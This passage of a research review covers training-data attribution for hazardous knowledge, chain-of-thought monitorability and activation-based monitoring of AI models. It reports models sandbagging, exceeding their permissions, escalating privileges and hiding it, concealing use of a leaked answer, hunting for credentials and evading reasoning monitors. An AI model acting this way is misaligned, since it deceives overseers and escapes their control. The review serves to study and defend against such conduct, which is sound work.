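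Quirke and colleagues also applied MAGIC to hazardous biology. They fine-tuned one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models on 130 million tokens, mostly from the text that the WMDP project had collected for unlearning. MAGIC then estimated how much each token contributed to the model's performance on a stricter version of WMDP's biology test. When they removed the most influential 10% of tokens and retrained, the loss on the test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%, so MAGIC had identified text that affected performance. But it searched only the fine-tuning data and estimated influence on average performance across a whole test, which is much easier than tracing one answer through trillions of tokens.

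An influential document also may not contain the answer. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the most influential examples do not always state the relevant fact, although they do so more often in larger models. For example, a paper on how detergents damage cell membranes could help a model explain what soap does to influenza without mentioning the virus.

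### Searching for the same words

A much faster approach is to search the training data for the answer's wording. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace* to do this for OLMo, a family of open models whose training data are public. For the largest of these models, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. Its index sorts every position in the training text by the words that follow it, so the tool can find a phrase much as a reader finds a word in a dictionary.

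For each word of the answer, the tool finds the longest passage starting there that occurs verbatim in the training data. It discards any passage contained in a longer one. It then multiplies the frequencies of each passage's tokens and keeps the passages with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. This favours long and unusual passages, such as "norovirus has no lipid envelope", over stock phrases. The tool retrieves up to ten documents for each remaining passage and ranks them by how closely their vocabulary matches the conversation. The search took about 4.5 seconds for an average answer of 458 tokens.

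Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the answer, or even as supporting evidence for it. If all fifty webpages contain the same sentence about norovirus, they match equally well, whether or not the model learned anything from them. The model may also have learned the fact from a page that words it differently, and the search would miss that page.

Small edits can also hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted a match, leaving short fragments that occur in many programs, so for passages longer than 15 tokens the true source no longer ranked first. A method that compares overall patterns in the code was much less sensitive to renaming. An exploit that a model has lightly rewritten would presumably be hard to trace for the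 same reason.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the tool on a model's moral judgments and found that 86% of the matched tokens were in its reasoning and only about 1% in its decision. A decision is much shorter than the reasoning before it, which probably explains part of the difference. Still, most matches showed where the model might have found its phrasing but didn't explain its decision. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, likewise concludes that verbatim matching works well for memorised facts but cannot explain how a model combined several sources.

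### Support without proof of cause

Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tested attribution methods in *DataDignity* using a dataset in which they knew the source of every fact. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about things that don't exist, and trained nine open models on the articles and on rewritten versions of them. They then asked the models short questions about the contents. An attribution method had to find the article behind each answer, or a rewritten version that kept the relevant fact.

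The collection also included "anti-documents", which keep an article's topic, names and style but remove or alter the facts that answer the questions. In the norovirus example, an anti-document would be a page about the virus that never mentions its lack of an envelope. A method that matches only on topic would still rank that page highly.

The strongest of 11 text-search methods placed a correct source among its top ten results in 37.3% of cases on average. A ranking model trained on examples with known sources raised this to 52.2%. The two methods scored 55.7% and 77.2% on direct questions, but 12.0% and 17.7% on indirect ones. Someone trying to extract hazardous information may well avoid asking for it directly, so the lower figures could be closer to what an investigator would face. A real training set is also much larger, and no one would have thousands of answers with known sources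 to train a ranking model on.

Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier treat a document's high rank as evidence that it supports the answer, but not as a definitive claim that it caused the answer. Even if the ranking is correct, removing the top-ranked document might not change the answer, because other versions of the same article could also support it.

### Starting from a harmful answer

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared attribution methods on a more practical problem. They added fewer than 100 unsafe examples to 10,000 harmless conversations, fine-tuned a model on the mixture and tested whether each method could find the unsafe examples. Each method received a few reference prompts with unsafe answers from the same source, and ranked the training data by estimated influence on those answers. They scored each ranking by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1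 if every unsafe example ranks above every harmless one and about 0.007 if the ranking is random.

The table shows the results for Pythia-1B, a small open model, with unsafe examples from a collection called JailbreakBench. For the second column of scores, the training data also included 100 examples that resembled the unsafe ones but had safe answers, such as refusals. For the last column, the training data had none of these look-alikes, and the methods tried to trace the model's own unsafe answers instead of the reference answers.

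| Method | How it scores a training example | Reference answers | With safe look-alikes | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad Dot | Product of the two gradients | 0.999 | 0.396 | Below 0.01 |
| Grad Sim | Angle between the gradients | 1.000 | 0.434 | Below 0.01 |
| LESS | Angle, after a correction for the training algorithm | 1.000 | 0.484 | Below 0.01 |
| DataInf | Influence with a simplified Hessian | 0.999 | 0.396 | Below 0.01 |
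| EK-FAC | Influence with a more detailed Hessian | 1.000 | 0.373 | Below 0.01 |

The methods scored lower when safe look-alikes were included, which shows that they responded partly to subject and style, as many monitors do. WildGuard, a safety classifier that assesses the training examples without using any information about the model, scored 0.989 without the look-alikes and 0.972 with them.

The failure on the model's own answers is more serious for an investigator, who would be tracing a harmful answer that a deployed model wrote. On a second collection of unsafe examples, the methods scored 0.48 to 0.72 with reference answers, but their scores also fell below 0.01 with the model's own. Jiao and colleagues suggest that a model's own responses add noise to the gradients, but they compare the two kinds of answer only for Pythia-1B.

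Paulo and colleagues got useful results by contrasting a model's own answers. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on thousands of examples of bad career advice, which also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. To measure influence, they sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions and gave the harmful and harmless ones opposite signs, so that features common to all the answers, such as being written in English, largely cancelled out. An investigator might therefore do better to ask the deployed model the same question many times and compare its harmful answers with its harmless ones than to trace one logged answer. That would show which documents encourage harmful answers in general, though perhaps not where the logged answer came from.

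When Paulo and colleagues removed the 20% of examples with the most influence and retrained, the rate of harmful answers fell from about 45% to 40%. Removing the 20% with the least influence raised the rate to almost 55%, while removing a random 20% barely changed it. Removing the examples that WildGuard rated most harmful also had no significant effect, so harmfulness and influence are different properties. Jiao and colleagues found something similar with Llama-3.2-1B on their second collection of unsafe examples. WildGuard detected the unsafe examples better than LESS did, but removing the 30 examples it ranked highest lowered the rate of the most harmful answers only from 68% to 66%. Removing the 30 that LESS ranked highest lowered it to 54%, close to the 52% of a model trained without any unsafe examples. With Pythia-1B on JailbreakBench, however, every filtering method they tested by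 retraining left the rate higher than no filtering did.

### Comparing activations instead of gradients

Xiao and Aranguri (2026) developed a method that needs less compute in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* and tested it on a fault that nobody had introduced on purpose. OLMo 2 7B was trained on 378,341 preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, an answer to prefer and an answer to reject. After this training, the model complied with about 7% of a set of harmful requests that came with an unrelated formatting instruction, up from almost none before.

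The method works in activation space, using the model as it was before the preference training. The researchers fed it harmful and harmless answers to the same prompts and subtracted the average activations for the harmless answers from those for the harmful ones. The result, averaged over 150 prompts, is a direction v that represents the fault. For each training pair d, they made the same kind of subtraction, preferred answer minus rejected answer, to get a direction v(d). The pair's score is the cosine similarity of the two directions:

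score(d) = v·v(d) / (‖v‖ ‖v(d)‖)

If v were (3, 4), a pair with v(d) = (6, 8) would score 1 because it pushes the model in the same direction. A pair with (4, −3) would score 0, and one with (−3, −4) would score −1. In many of the top-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. The automated process that graded the answers had apparently labelled them the wrong way round.

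To test whether these pairs caused the fault, Xiao and Aranguri removed the highest-ranked ones and repeated the preference training. They compared their method with LESS and with a language model that rated how toxic the two answers in each pair were. With no pairs removed, the model gave harmful answers to 7.63% of the test requests.

| Ranking method | Cost of ranking all pairs | Harmful after removing 3,000 (%) | After removing 12,000 (%) | After removing 30,000 (%) |
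|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation directions | $30 | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 |
| LESS | $320 | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 |
| Language model as judge | $500 | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 |
| Random choice | – | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 |

All three methods did better than random removal, so they had found pairs that contributed to the fault. The new method needed less than a tenth of the computation of either of the others. It also achieved the lowest rate of the fault of any removal, but only when 30,000 pairs, or about 8% of the data, were removed. It was the worst of the three at picking out 3,000 pairs, which matters more to someone who intends to read the documents. Random removals produced rates from 6.67% to 8.18%, so small differences between methods may come from retraining. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the top 30,000 pairs reduced the rate further, to 1.66%, but also lowered the model's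 score on a mathematics test from 72.5% to 68.2%.

The method traced the model's willingness to comply. The facts in a harmful answer may come from different documents, which the model was trained on long before the preference training. An investigator therefore needs to find both where the model learned the information and where it learned to give it out. The evidence for the method covers only one kind of fault in one family of models. Xiao and Aranguri say that OLMo is the only recent, competitive open family for which the data and intermediate models needed for the retraining check are public.

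### Access, cost and live use

In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what an outsider could do. Someone who has the training data but not the model can train a substitute on the same data and measure the data's influence on that substitute. This worked reasonably well when the substitute had the same general architecture as the original, even if its size differed, but failed when the architecture was different. All their experiments assumed access to the full training data, and attribution is largely unworkable without it. For most commercial models, this means only the developer can investigate.

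Two methods from 2026 reduce the storage or time that tracing takes for those who do have access. *LoRIF* (2026) stores compressed gradients for reuse on later questions, and needs 2.3 to 20 times less storage than an earlier method of similar quality. It handled a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. *STRIDE* (2026) traces influence through a model's main training and runs more than ten times as fast as the best earlier methods. The largest model tested had 1.38 billion parameters and learned from 18 billion tokens, less than 1% of the training data that OLMoTrace searches.

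None of these methods is ready for monitoring live conversations. Text search is fast enough to run after each answer but cannot show that a document caused it, and gradient methods need hours of preparation before the first query. Attribution is more useful after a live monitor or a user has reported a problem. Once the developer has ruled out the prompt, uploaded files and search results as the source, a text search could produce a shortlist of documents for an influence method to rank.

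Confirming the result still requires training a model without the suspected documents. That is affordable for fine-tuning but rarely for a large model's main training, so a developer might run the check on a smaller model. But Paulo and colleagues found that influence scores worked best on the model that produced them and only partly carried over to others. A document that has no effect on the smaller model could still have affected the deployed one.

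## What written reasoning reveals about the information used

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought is much easier to read than gradients or activations, and a monitor can check it while the model is still working.

A hospital manager might ask a chatbot to plan the cleaning of a ward after outbreaks of influenza and norovirus. The chatbot may write that norovirus has no fatty envelope, so alcohol gel will not be enough and staff will need a bleach solution for some surfaces. A reader can then see which facts about viruses went into the plan.

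A model often has to write such steps down. It produces each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can work through in a row. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can read it back and continue from there. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) cites a 2025 argument by Korbak and colleagues that models often need to write out their reasoning to solve complex problems, even if their explanations of easy answers are unreliable.

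The argument is weaker for single facts. A model can recall that norovirus has no envelope without writing anything first, and it can answer many WMDP questions the same way.

### The hint experiment

To find out whether written reasoning includes the information that shaped an answer, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, once on its own and once with a clue pointing to one of the options. If the model switches to that option, the clue changed the answer, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the clue.

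*Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) sorts the outcomes into three categories. In an invented example, the question is which virus has no fatty envelope, and the clue is that an expert chose measles.

| Answer without the clue | Answer with the clue | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Norovirus | Measles | Motivated: the clue changed the answer |
| Norovirus | Norovirus | Resistant: the model ignored the clue |
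| Measles | Measles | Aligned: the model would have chosen measles anyway |

The best-known results come from an Anthropic study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). When a clue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the clue 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. One type of clue told the model it had gained unauthorised access to a system and gave it the answer found there. Claude mentioned this clue 41% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 19%. DeepSeek-R1 was therefore less likely to mention improperly obtained information than other clues, as one might expect, but Claude was more likely to. Both models are now old, so these figures are mainly a historical baseline.

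Mirtaheri and Belkin tested three small open models, Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, by adding clues suggesting an answer to questions about general knowledge, science, common sense and algebra. The most influential clue was an answer placed in the conversation as if the model had already given it. An expert's opinion had less influence, and an answer hidden in the formatting tags around the question had the least. The models resisted clues most often on algebra, where they could work out the answer themselves.

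### Judging reasoning from the text alone

Reasoning that leaves out a clue can still look sound. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) gives an example in which Llama-3.1-8B first answered an algebra question with option E. When given a clue pointing to the correct option, B, it wrote a convincing derivation of B that never mentioned the clue.

Angdembay and colleagues tested how well GPT-4o-mini could spot misleading reasoning in 1,303 examples that people had labelled. They gave it the question, the options and the reasoning, but not the correct answer. Its AUROC was 0.782 overall, 0.830 when the reasoning led to a correct answer and 0.679 when it led to an incorrect one. The lower figure matters more because 69% of the misleading reasoning led to incorrect answers.

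Angdembay and colleagues also examined a common automatic test that removes one reasoning step at a time and measures how much the probability of the final answer changes. A large change is supposed to mean that the model used the step. But the test's AUROC was 0.349, worse than guessing, because it tended to rate misleading reasoning as more genuine than honest reasoning. They suggest that a model that has solved a problem can often fill in a missing step, whereas a made-up justification no longer supports the answer without it.

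According to earlier work, a clue that the model doesn't mention can also affect its answer through the written reasoning. A model told that the answer is measles might write a comparison of the four viruses that is slanted towards measles, then base its answer on that comparison. The reasoning would be a real cause of the answer but would omit the clue that slanted it.

### Finding an unmentioned clue in the activations

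Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to identify the hinted option from a model's activations at the end of its reasoning. For two of the three types of clue, they excluded any reasoning that contained the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata". The probes were right more than 86% of the time in every setting for Qwen and Gemma. They were less accurate for Llama, but still far better than the 20% to 25% expected from guessing.

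In one test on Qwen, the probe's accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell almost to chance in the middle and rose to 95% near the end. The model may return to the clue as it settles on an answer.

The probes also identified the hinted option accurately when the model had ignored the clue, so their accuracy shows that the model had recognised the clue but not that it had used it to answer. The clue was in the prompt, so it is unsurprising that the activations contained it.

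To test for use, Mirtaheri and Belkin took cases in which the model gave the hinted answer and trained probes to separate motivated answers from aligned ones. These probes compare new activations, x, with labelled examples, x′, using a measure of similarity:

K(x, x′) = exp(−(1/L)·√((x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′)))

The constant L sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and the table of numbers M determines which differences count. If activations were lists of two numbers and M were diagonal with entries 4 and 0, a difference in the first number would count double and a difference in the second would not count. Training repeatedly adjusts M to emphasise the directions that best predict the label.

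Mirtaheri and Belkin compared the probes with GPT-5-nano, a small language model that read the prompt, the reasoning and the answer.

| Task | When the probe reads the activations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Separate motivated from aligned answers | After the reasoning | Better than GPT-5-nano, by a clear margin for Qwen and Gemma and a small one for Llama |
| Separate motivated from aligned answers | Before the reasoning | About as good as GPT-5-nano reading the full reasoning |
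| Separate motivated answers from all others | Before the reasoning | AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82 |

Activations therefore help show both whether a clue changed the answer and which option it favoured. The comparison was somewhat tilted towards the probes, because they were trained on thousands of labelled examples while GPT-5-nano had only written instructions. A stronger language model might also have done better.

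A probe that works before the reasoning starts may be predicting that the model is easy to sway on a particular question. The same may be true of Oldfield and colleagues' monitors, which could predict the effect of a hint the model had not yet seen. Mirtaheri and Belkin have not tested whether the features their probes rely on help cause the model to change its answer. They also used only multiple-choice questions with explicit clues, which are far simpler than a request that draws on the model's stored knowledge of virology.

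### Computation that leaves no readable trace

A model can also do useful computation without writing any meaningful reasoning. Baherwani and colleagues had 13 models answer without writing out any reasoning, either straight after the question or after a string of filler tokens, such as the numbers from 1 to 100. The filler was the same for every question, so it contained no information about the answer, but it gave the model more positions at which to compute. Each prompt also included ten solved examples in the same format.

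The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models. The arithmetic problems combined five to seven operations, and the multiplication problems used four-digit numbers.

| Model | Arithmetic | Arithmetic with filler | Multiplication | Multiplication with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
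| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 65.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |

Filler helped several models substantially on at least one task, but GLM-5 did not improve significantly on either. GPT-5.5 scored above 98% on both tasks without filler, so it hardly needed it. For GPT-5.5 and two other models, the researchers could not insert the filler themselves, which makes those results less reliable.

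In another experiment, Opus 4.5 had a second task that its output would not reveal. It had to write "N/A" instead of the product whenever the product was odd. It did so in 33.5% of the odd cases without filler and 44.5% with filler, and it multiplied just as accurately in the remaining cases. This rule is very simple to apply, because whether a product is odd depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. Filler did not significantly improve performance on two harder rules.

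Baherwani and colleagues then examined the activations of Qwen3-235B, an open model. On a task about counting variables in computer code, linear probes could read the correct answer more accurately from activations at the filler tokens than from activations without filler. That would be useful to a monitor, although the model may not use the information that the probes find. In one multiplication test, filler helped even when the researchers stopped those tokens from drawing on the question, so some of the benefit must come from something other than hidden work on the problem.

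All the tasks were artificial, and filler helped far less than ordinary written reasoning would have. Baherwani and colleagues also tried to train Qwen3-235B to hide its work on one question inside its reasoning about another, but it never learned to. The results show that a model can do short calculations without a readable trace, but they don't show that it could plan a long project that way.

### What OpenAI measured on GPT-6 Astra

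Models are quickly getting better at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of this by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, using competition mathematics problems. Without written reasoning, Astra succeeded about half the time on problems that take people 30.9 minutes, a measure called its time horizon. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 3.6 minutes. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI has no current plans to let users switch Astra's reasoning off completely, but the model can still keep its written reasoning very short.

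OpenAI tests monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can work out what a model did, in three ways.

| Type of test | Example | What the monitor has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | The researchers add a hint | Whether the hint changed the answer |
| Process | Only certain theorems can solve a mathematics problem | Which steps the model took |
| Outcome | A coding task gives the model a chance to cheat | Whether the model cheated |

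Process tests come closest to monitoring the use of stored knowledge, because the model has to supply the theorem itself. The intervention tests are a more recent version of the 2025 hint experiment, but OpenAI does not summarise them as a simple rate of mentions. It uses a score that depends on both kinds of mistake:

g-mean² = (share of positive cases caught) × (share of negative cases cleared)

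A monitor that flags 80% of the cases in which a hint changed the answer and leaves 90% of the others unflagged would score 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor and compared what the monitor could learn from the reasoning alone, from the actions and answers alone, and from everything together. When the monitor had only the reasoning, Astra scored lower than Sol at most reasoning lengths, though the gap narrowed when the reasoning was long. Astra also scored lower at most lengths when the monitor had everything. It scored higher when the monitor had only actions and answers, but OpenAI attributes part of that improvement to the monitor's mistakes on Sol's outputs.

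Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter, sometimes empty, reasoning. Longer reasoning did not close the gap on two of the tests. On one of these, a set of health questions called Patient Opinion, the added information shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification. Yet Astra's final answers on the same test cited the added information more often than Sol's did. A monitor that read only the reasoning could therefore miss the influence of information that Astra cited in its answer to the user.

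OpenAI also tested how well models can control the content of their reasoning by giving them instructions such as to avoid certain words. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model released later in September, followed it in 23.2%, so the increase varies considerably within one generation.

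In one example involving stored knowledge, OpenAI asked GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told them to think about something else. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol still named a possible answer in their reasoning. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near a window, then answered correctly, so it must have recalled the fact without writing it in its reasoning.

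Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI instructed it to, but it could not hide long reasoning. OpenAI had it secretly solve mathematics problems during programming work. The problems took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and a monitor that read everything always detected the side task. OpenAI concludes that the danger of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little written reasoning.

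Outside researchers often receive only summaries of the reasoning. In the UK institute's tests, up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks. The institute could generally follow Astra's full reasoning, but found it more compressed than earlier models' reasoning, with more unclear phrases.

### What OpenAI relies on besides the reasoning

OpenAI does not yet know why Astra has so much more control over its reasoning. It is fairly confident that it did not, to any significant extent, directly reward or penalise the content of the reasoning, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture are not responsible. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses looped transformers, which run text through the same layers several times, allowing more computation before each token. The experts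 Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning monitorable.

OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's monitorability has decreased and that auditors need methods beyond reading its reasoning. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that "our ability to rely on CoT [chain-of-thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing", according to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the release.

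OpenAI now treats the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to behave as intended, as the main protection against misconduct, with monitoring as an additional layer. For Astra, monitoring covers all tool use by outside customers, and the monitor reads actions and outputs as well as reasoning. This is separate from the classifiers that screen for dangerous subjects. OpenAI is also studying monitors that read activations, and "confessions", in which a model reports its own misconduct. It says it will not accept further loss of monitorability beyond a limit, which it has not specified, unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

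Some of the evidence that Astra is better aligned depends on its written reasoning, which has become less informative. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misconduct 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor based its judgments on the models' reasoning, so part of the drop could be due to Astra revealing less. Other tests looked at what the models did. For example, when the system warned them that an action was not allowed, Sol tried to get around the restriction in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. This improvement is harder to explain by a change in how the models write.

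### When the reasoning does not mention the knowledge

How much silence tells a monitor depends on how often the model would mention the knowledge if it used it. Call that probability m, and suppose that the model never mentions the knowledge when it does not use it. After reasoning that leaves the knowledge out, the probability that the model used it is

P(used | silent) = P(used)·(1 − m) / [P(used)·(1 − m) + P(not used)]

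Suppose a monitor puts the chance that a model used a piece of information at 50% before reading its reasoning. If the model mentions such information in 25% of the cases where it uses it, roughly the rate at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned clues, finding no mention lowers the chance only to 43%. If the rate is 95%, finding no mention lowers the chance to about 5%.

The value of m varies by task. A developer can get some idea of it by checking whether the model succeeds with its reasoning switched off. If the model succeeds, as it might on the student's question about soap, then written reasoning that doesn't mention stored knowledge is very weak evidence that the model used none. If it fails without thousands of tokens of reasoning, it probably could not have done the whole task without some of the work appearing in what it wrote.

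Even long written reasoning may omit individual facts. The chatbot planning the hospital cleaning might write a long schedule that assigns bleach to the norovirus rooms without mentioning that norovirus has no envelope. A monitor could then follow the plan but miss the fact that determined the choice of bleach. Long reasoning therefore makes hidden planning less likely, but it does much less to rule out the use of a fact the model can recall in one step.

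Mentioning a fact doesn't prove that the chatbot used it, either. The chatbot might copy the choice of bleach from the hospital's guidelines and then write that norovirus has no envelope. To find out whether the choice depended on stored virology, a developer could rerun the request without the guidelines, once with the virology module on and once with it off, and compare the plans.

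## How conduct changes when a model uses off-limits information or skills

A model that draws on hazardous knowledge may also behave differently, for example by hiding how it reached an answer or by exceeding its permissions. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to measure the model's use of the knowledge and its behaviour in the same episodes. The experiments with virology modules, unlearning and filtered data measured how well models could answer questions or predict text, but didn't check whether the models misled anyone while doing so.

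The closest evidence comes from models that saw information their instructions prohibited, or used hacking skills on systems they had no permission to attack. These results may not carry over to a model that uses hazardous knowledge of virology, because prohibited information such as an answer in a database is not dangerous in itself. But they let us compare what a model knew or could do with how it behaved.

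### Using features to flag transcripts

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. During training, Anthropic monitored the model's activations for signs of misconduct. To do this, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the network, then used contrasting pairs of texts to find features for concepts chosen in advance, including deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task).

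Anthropic regularly sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and recorded each feature's highest activation in each transcript. It flagged a transcript if that value fell in the top 1% for a calibration set. A Claude model then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and Anthropic discarded groups in which the model being trained was only reading about the feature's concept or writing fiction involving it. Researchers read the most worrying of the remaining transcripts.

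This procedure is useful for finding transcripts to read, but the number of flags is a poor measure of how often the model misbehaves. If new transcripts resemble the calibration set, each feature will flag about 1% of them even when the model does nothing wrong. Using the highest activation also makes long transcripts more likely to be flagged, just as it gives a probe more false alarms on long texts.

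In one flagged transcript, a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the computer's files for the grading criteria, which it eventually found. In another, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it planned this, although the workaround was a valid solution. Anthropic worried that rewarding such episodes might teach the model to ignore restrictions in general. It sometimes fixed training problems that the features revealed, but never rewarded or penalised the feature activity. Watts and Sokol likewise recommend against rewarding or penalising module signals.

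The rates of misconduct come from a separate review, in which Claude Opus 4.6 summarised several hundred thousand training transcripts. The model being trained tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. In every case that Anthropic observed, it used the access only to complete its task. More broadly, in about 0.2% of episodes the model met a restriction and then gained more access to its computer.

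### An answer the model was not supposed to see

In one internal coding session, an early version of Mythos Preview had to estimate a number without reading certain database records that contained the answer. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted the exact value without disclosing that it had seen the answer, but widened the confidence interval, reasoning that it should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

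Anthropic examined which features were active at each point.

| What the model was doing | Active features, by Anthropic's labels |
|---|---|
| Writing the broad search | None of concern |
| Seeing the answer | Cheating, holding privileged information, "point of no return" |
| Writing that it had seen the answer by accident | Rationalising theft, "just following orders" |
| Choosing the confidence interval | Avoiding suspicion, strategic manipulation |

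The first row suggests that the search was a genuine mistake. The last row adds less, because the model had already written down why it widened the interval. Anthropic also used an activation verbalizer, a version of the model trained to describe activations in words. Its descriptions of this part of the session included a wish to avoid appearing to know the true answer. The verbalizer can invent details, so Anthropic trusts it mainly when the same idea appears at several tokens.

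It is less clear how much the model relied on the leaked answer. In its detailed account, Anthropic says the model submitted the leaked value. In a summary of what appears to be the same case, Anthropic says the model tried to solve the problem independently while making sure its answer was not too accurate. If the model worked out the value itself, it might have used the leak only to choose the interval. To check, a researcher could restart the session many times from just before the search, remove the answer from the results, and compare the new estimates and intervals with the originals.

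In a second case, the model lacked permission to edit some files and found a way to run code with privileges it was not supposed to have. It made the code delete itself afterwards and wrote in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean. That explanation is plausible, but features labelled as concealment and strategic manipulation were active while the model wrote and ran the code, which suggests a less innocent motive. Because the text is consistent with either motive, the conclusion depends much more on whether the labels are right than it did in the first case.

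Anthropic found such cover-ups in fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing, and its automated monitoring found clear cases in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts. All came from earlier versions of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic found no clear case in the final version. These figures include only detected cover-ups, and Anthropic warns that the rate could be higher in settings where models have more reason to hide something.

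One test of the final version did find similar behaviour. Anthropic repeated the transcript check for sandbagging that it had run on Opus 4.6, and a researcher reviewed the 20 most suspicious transcripts or parts of transcripts. In one, Mythos Preview used administrator access to find the correct answers to a prediction task. It could have submitted almost perfect predictions, but it chose a set with an error of 0.89 because a near-perfect result might look like cheating. Anthropic classifies this as possible sandbagging, although the model's stated aim was to avoid suspicion rather than to appear less capable. The model had also found a comment in the task's code suggesting that the evaluators wanted to see whether models would use this route, and it treated the comment as a possible justification.

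In four of the other 19 cases, the model found a way to cheat but submitted a worse, honest result instead. Being able to access prohibited information therefore did not determine how the model behaved.

### Steering a feature both ways

A feature that is active during misconduct may help cause it, help restrain it or do neither. To find out, Anthropic changed the activations and let the model continue. The method, called steering, adds a feature's direction, v, to the activations, h, at every token:

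h′ = h + s·n·v

Here v has length 1, n is the average size of the activations at that layer, and s is the strength. A positive s amplifies the feature, and a negative s pushes the activations in the opposite direction. When s is 0.1, the added vector is a tenth as large as typical activations.

Anthropic applied this to a session in which the model had to upload a signed software fix but lacked the credentials to do so. The model had searched for them, eventually in the memory of a running program, while a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active. If the feature simply drove the search, amplifying it should have made the model search more.

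Suppressing the feature and moderately amplifying it both reduced the model's searches for credentials. With the feature suppressed, the model continued the task by ordinary means and did not consider searching for them. With moderate amplification, it more often called the task unsafe and refused to continue. In some other settings, moderate amplification made misconduct more common, and only stronger amplification led to refusals.

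Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the idea of a risky action and a negative judgement of it. A little extra activity makes the idea more available, while a lot brings on a refusal. The chance of the action can be written as

P(acts) = P(considers it) × (1 − P(refuses, having considered it))

Some invented numbers show how the two effects could combine.

| Feature | Considers the action (%) | Refuses, having considered it (%) | Acts (%) |
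|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Unchanged | 60 | 10 | 54 |
| Slightly amplified | 90 | 20 | 72 |
| Strongly amplified | 95 | 95 | 5 |

If this is right, a high reading could come just before either a bad action or a refusal, so a monitor should not treat it as predicting misconduct. A developer who permanently suppressed the feature might also remove one of the things that make the model stop. As further support, Anthropic reports that the ten emotion directions most similar to this feature were all negative, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", though the similarity was only 0.13 on a scale where 1 means identical.

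Anthropic's experiment on destructive actions is stronger because it combines steering with a harmless comparison group. Researchers took real coding sessions, cut them off just before the model did something hard to reverse, such as deleting files without permission, and generated new continuations. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model write less deliberation and act destructively more often. Steering towards frustration, paranoia or a cautious personality had the opposite effects. Anthropic found the same pattern without steering when it compared the moments before destructive actions with similar moments before harmless ones. Steering may work mainly by changing how much the model deliberates, since deliberation made destructive actions less likely.

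These steering experiments used early versions of one model. Anthropic also found that the causal effect of a feature often changed during training, so a developer would have to repeat the tests on each new version.

### Hacking skill and attacks outside the test

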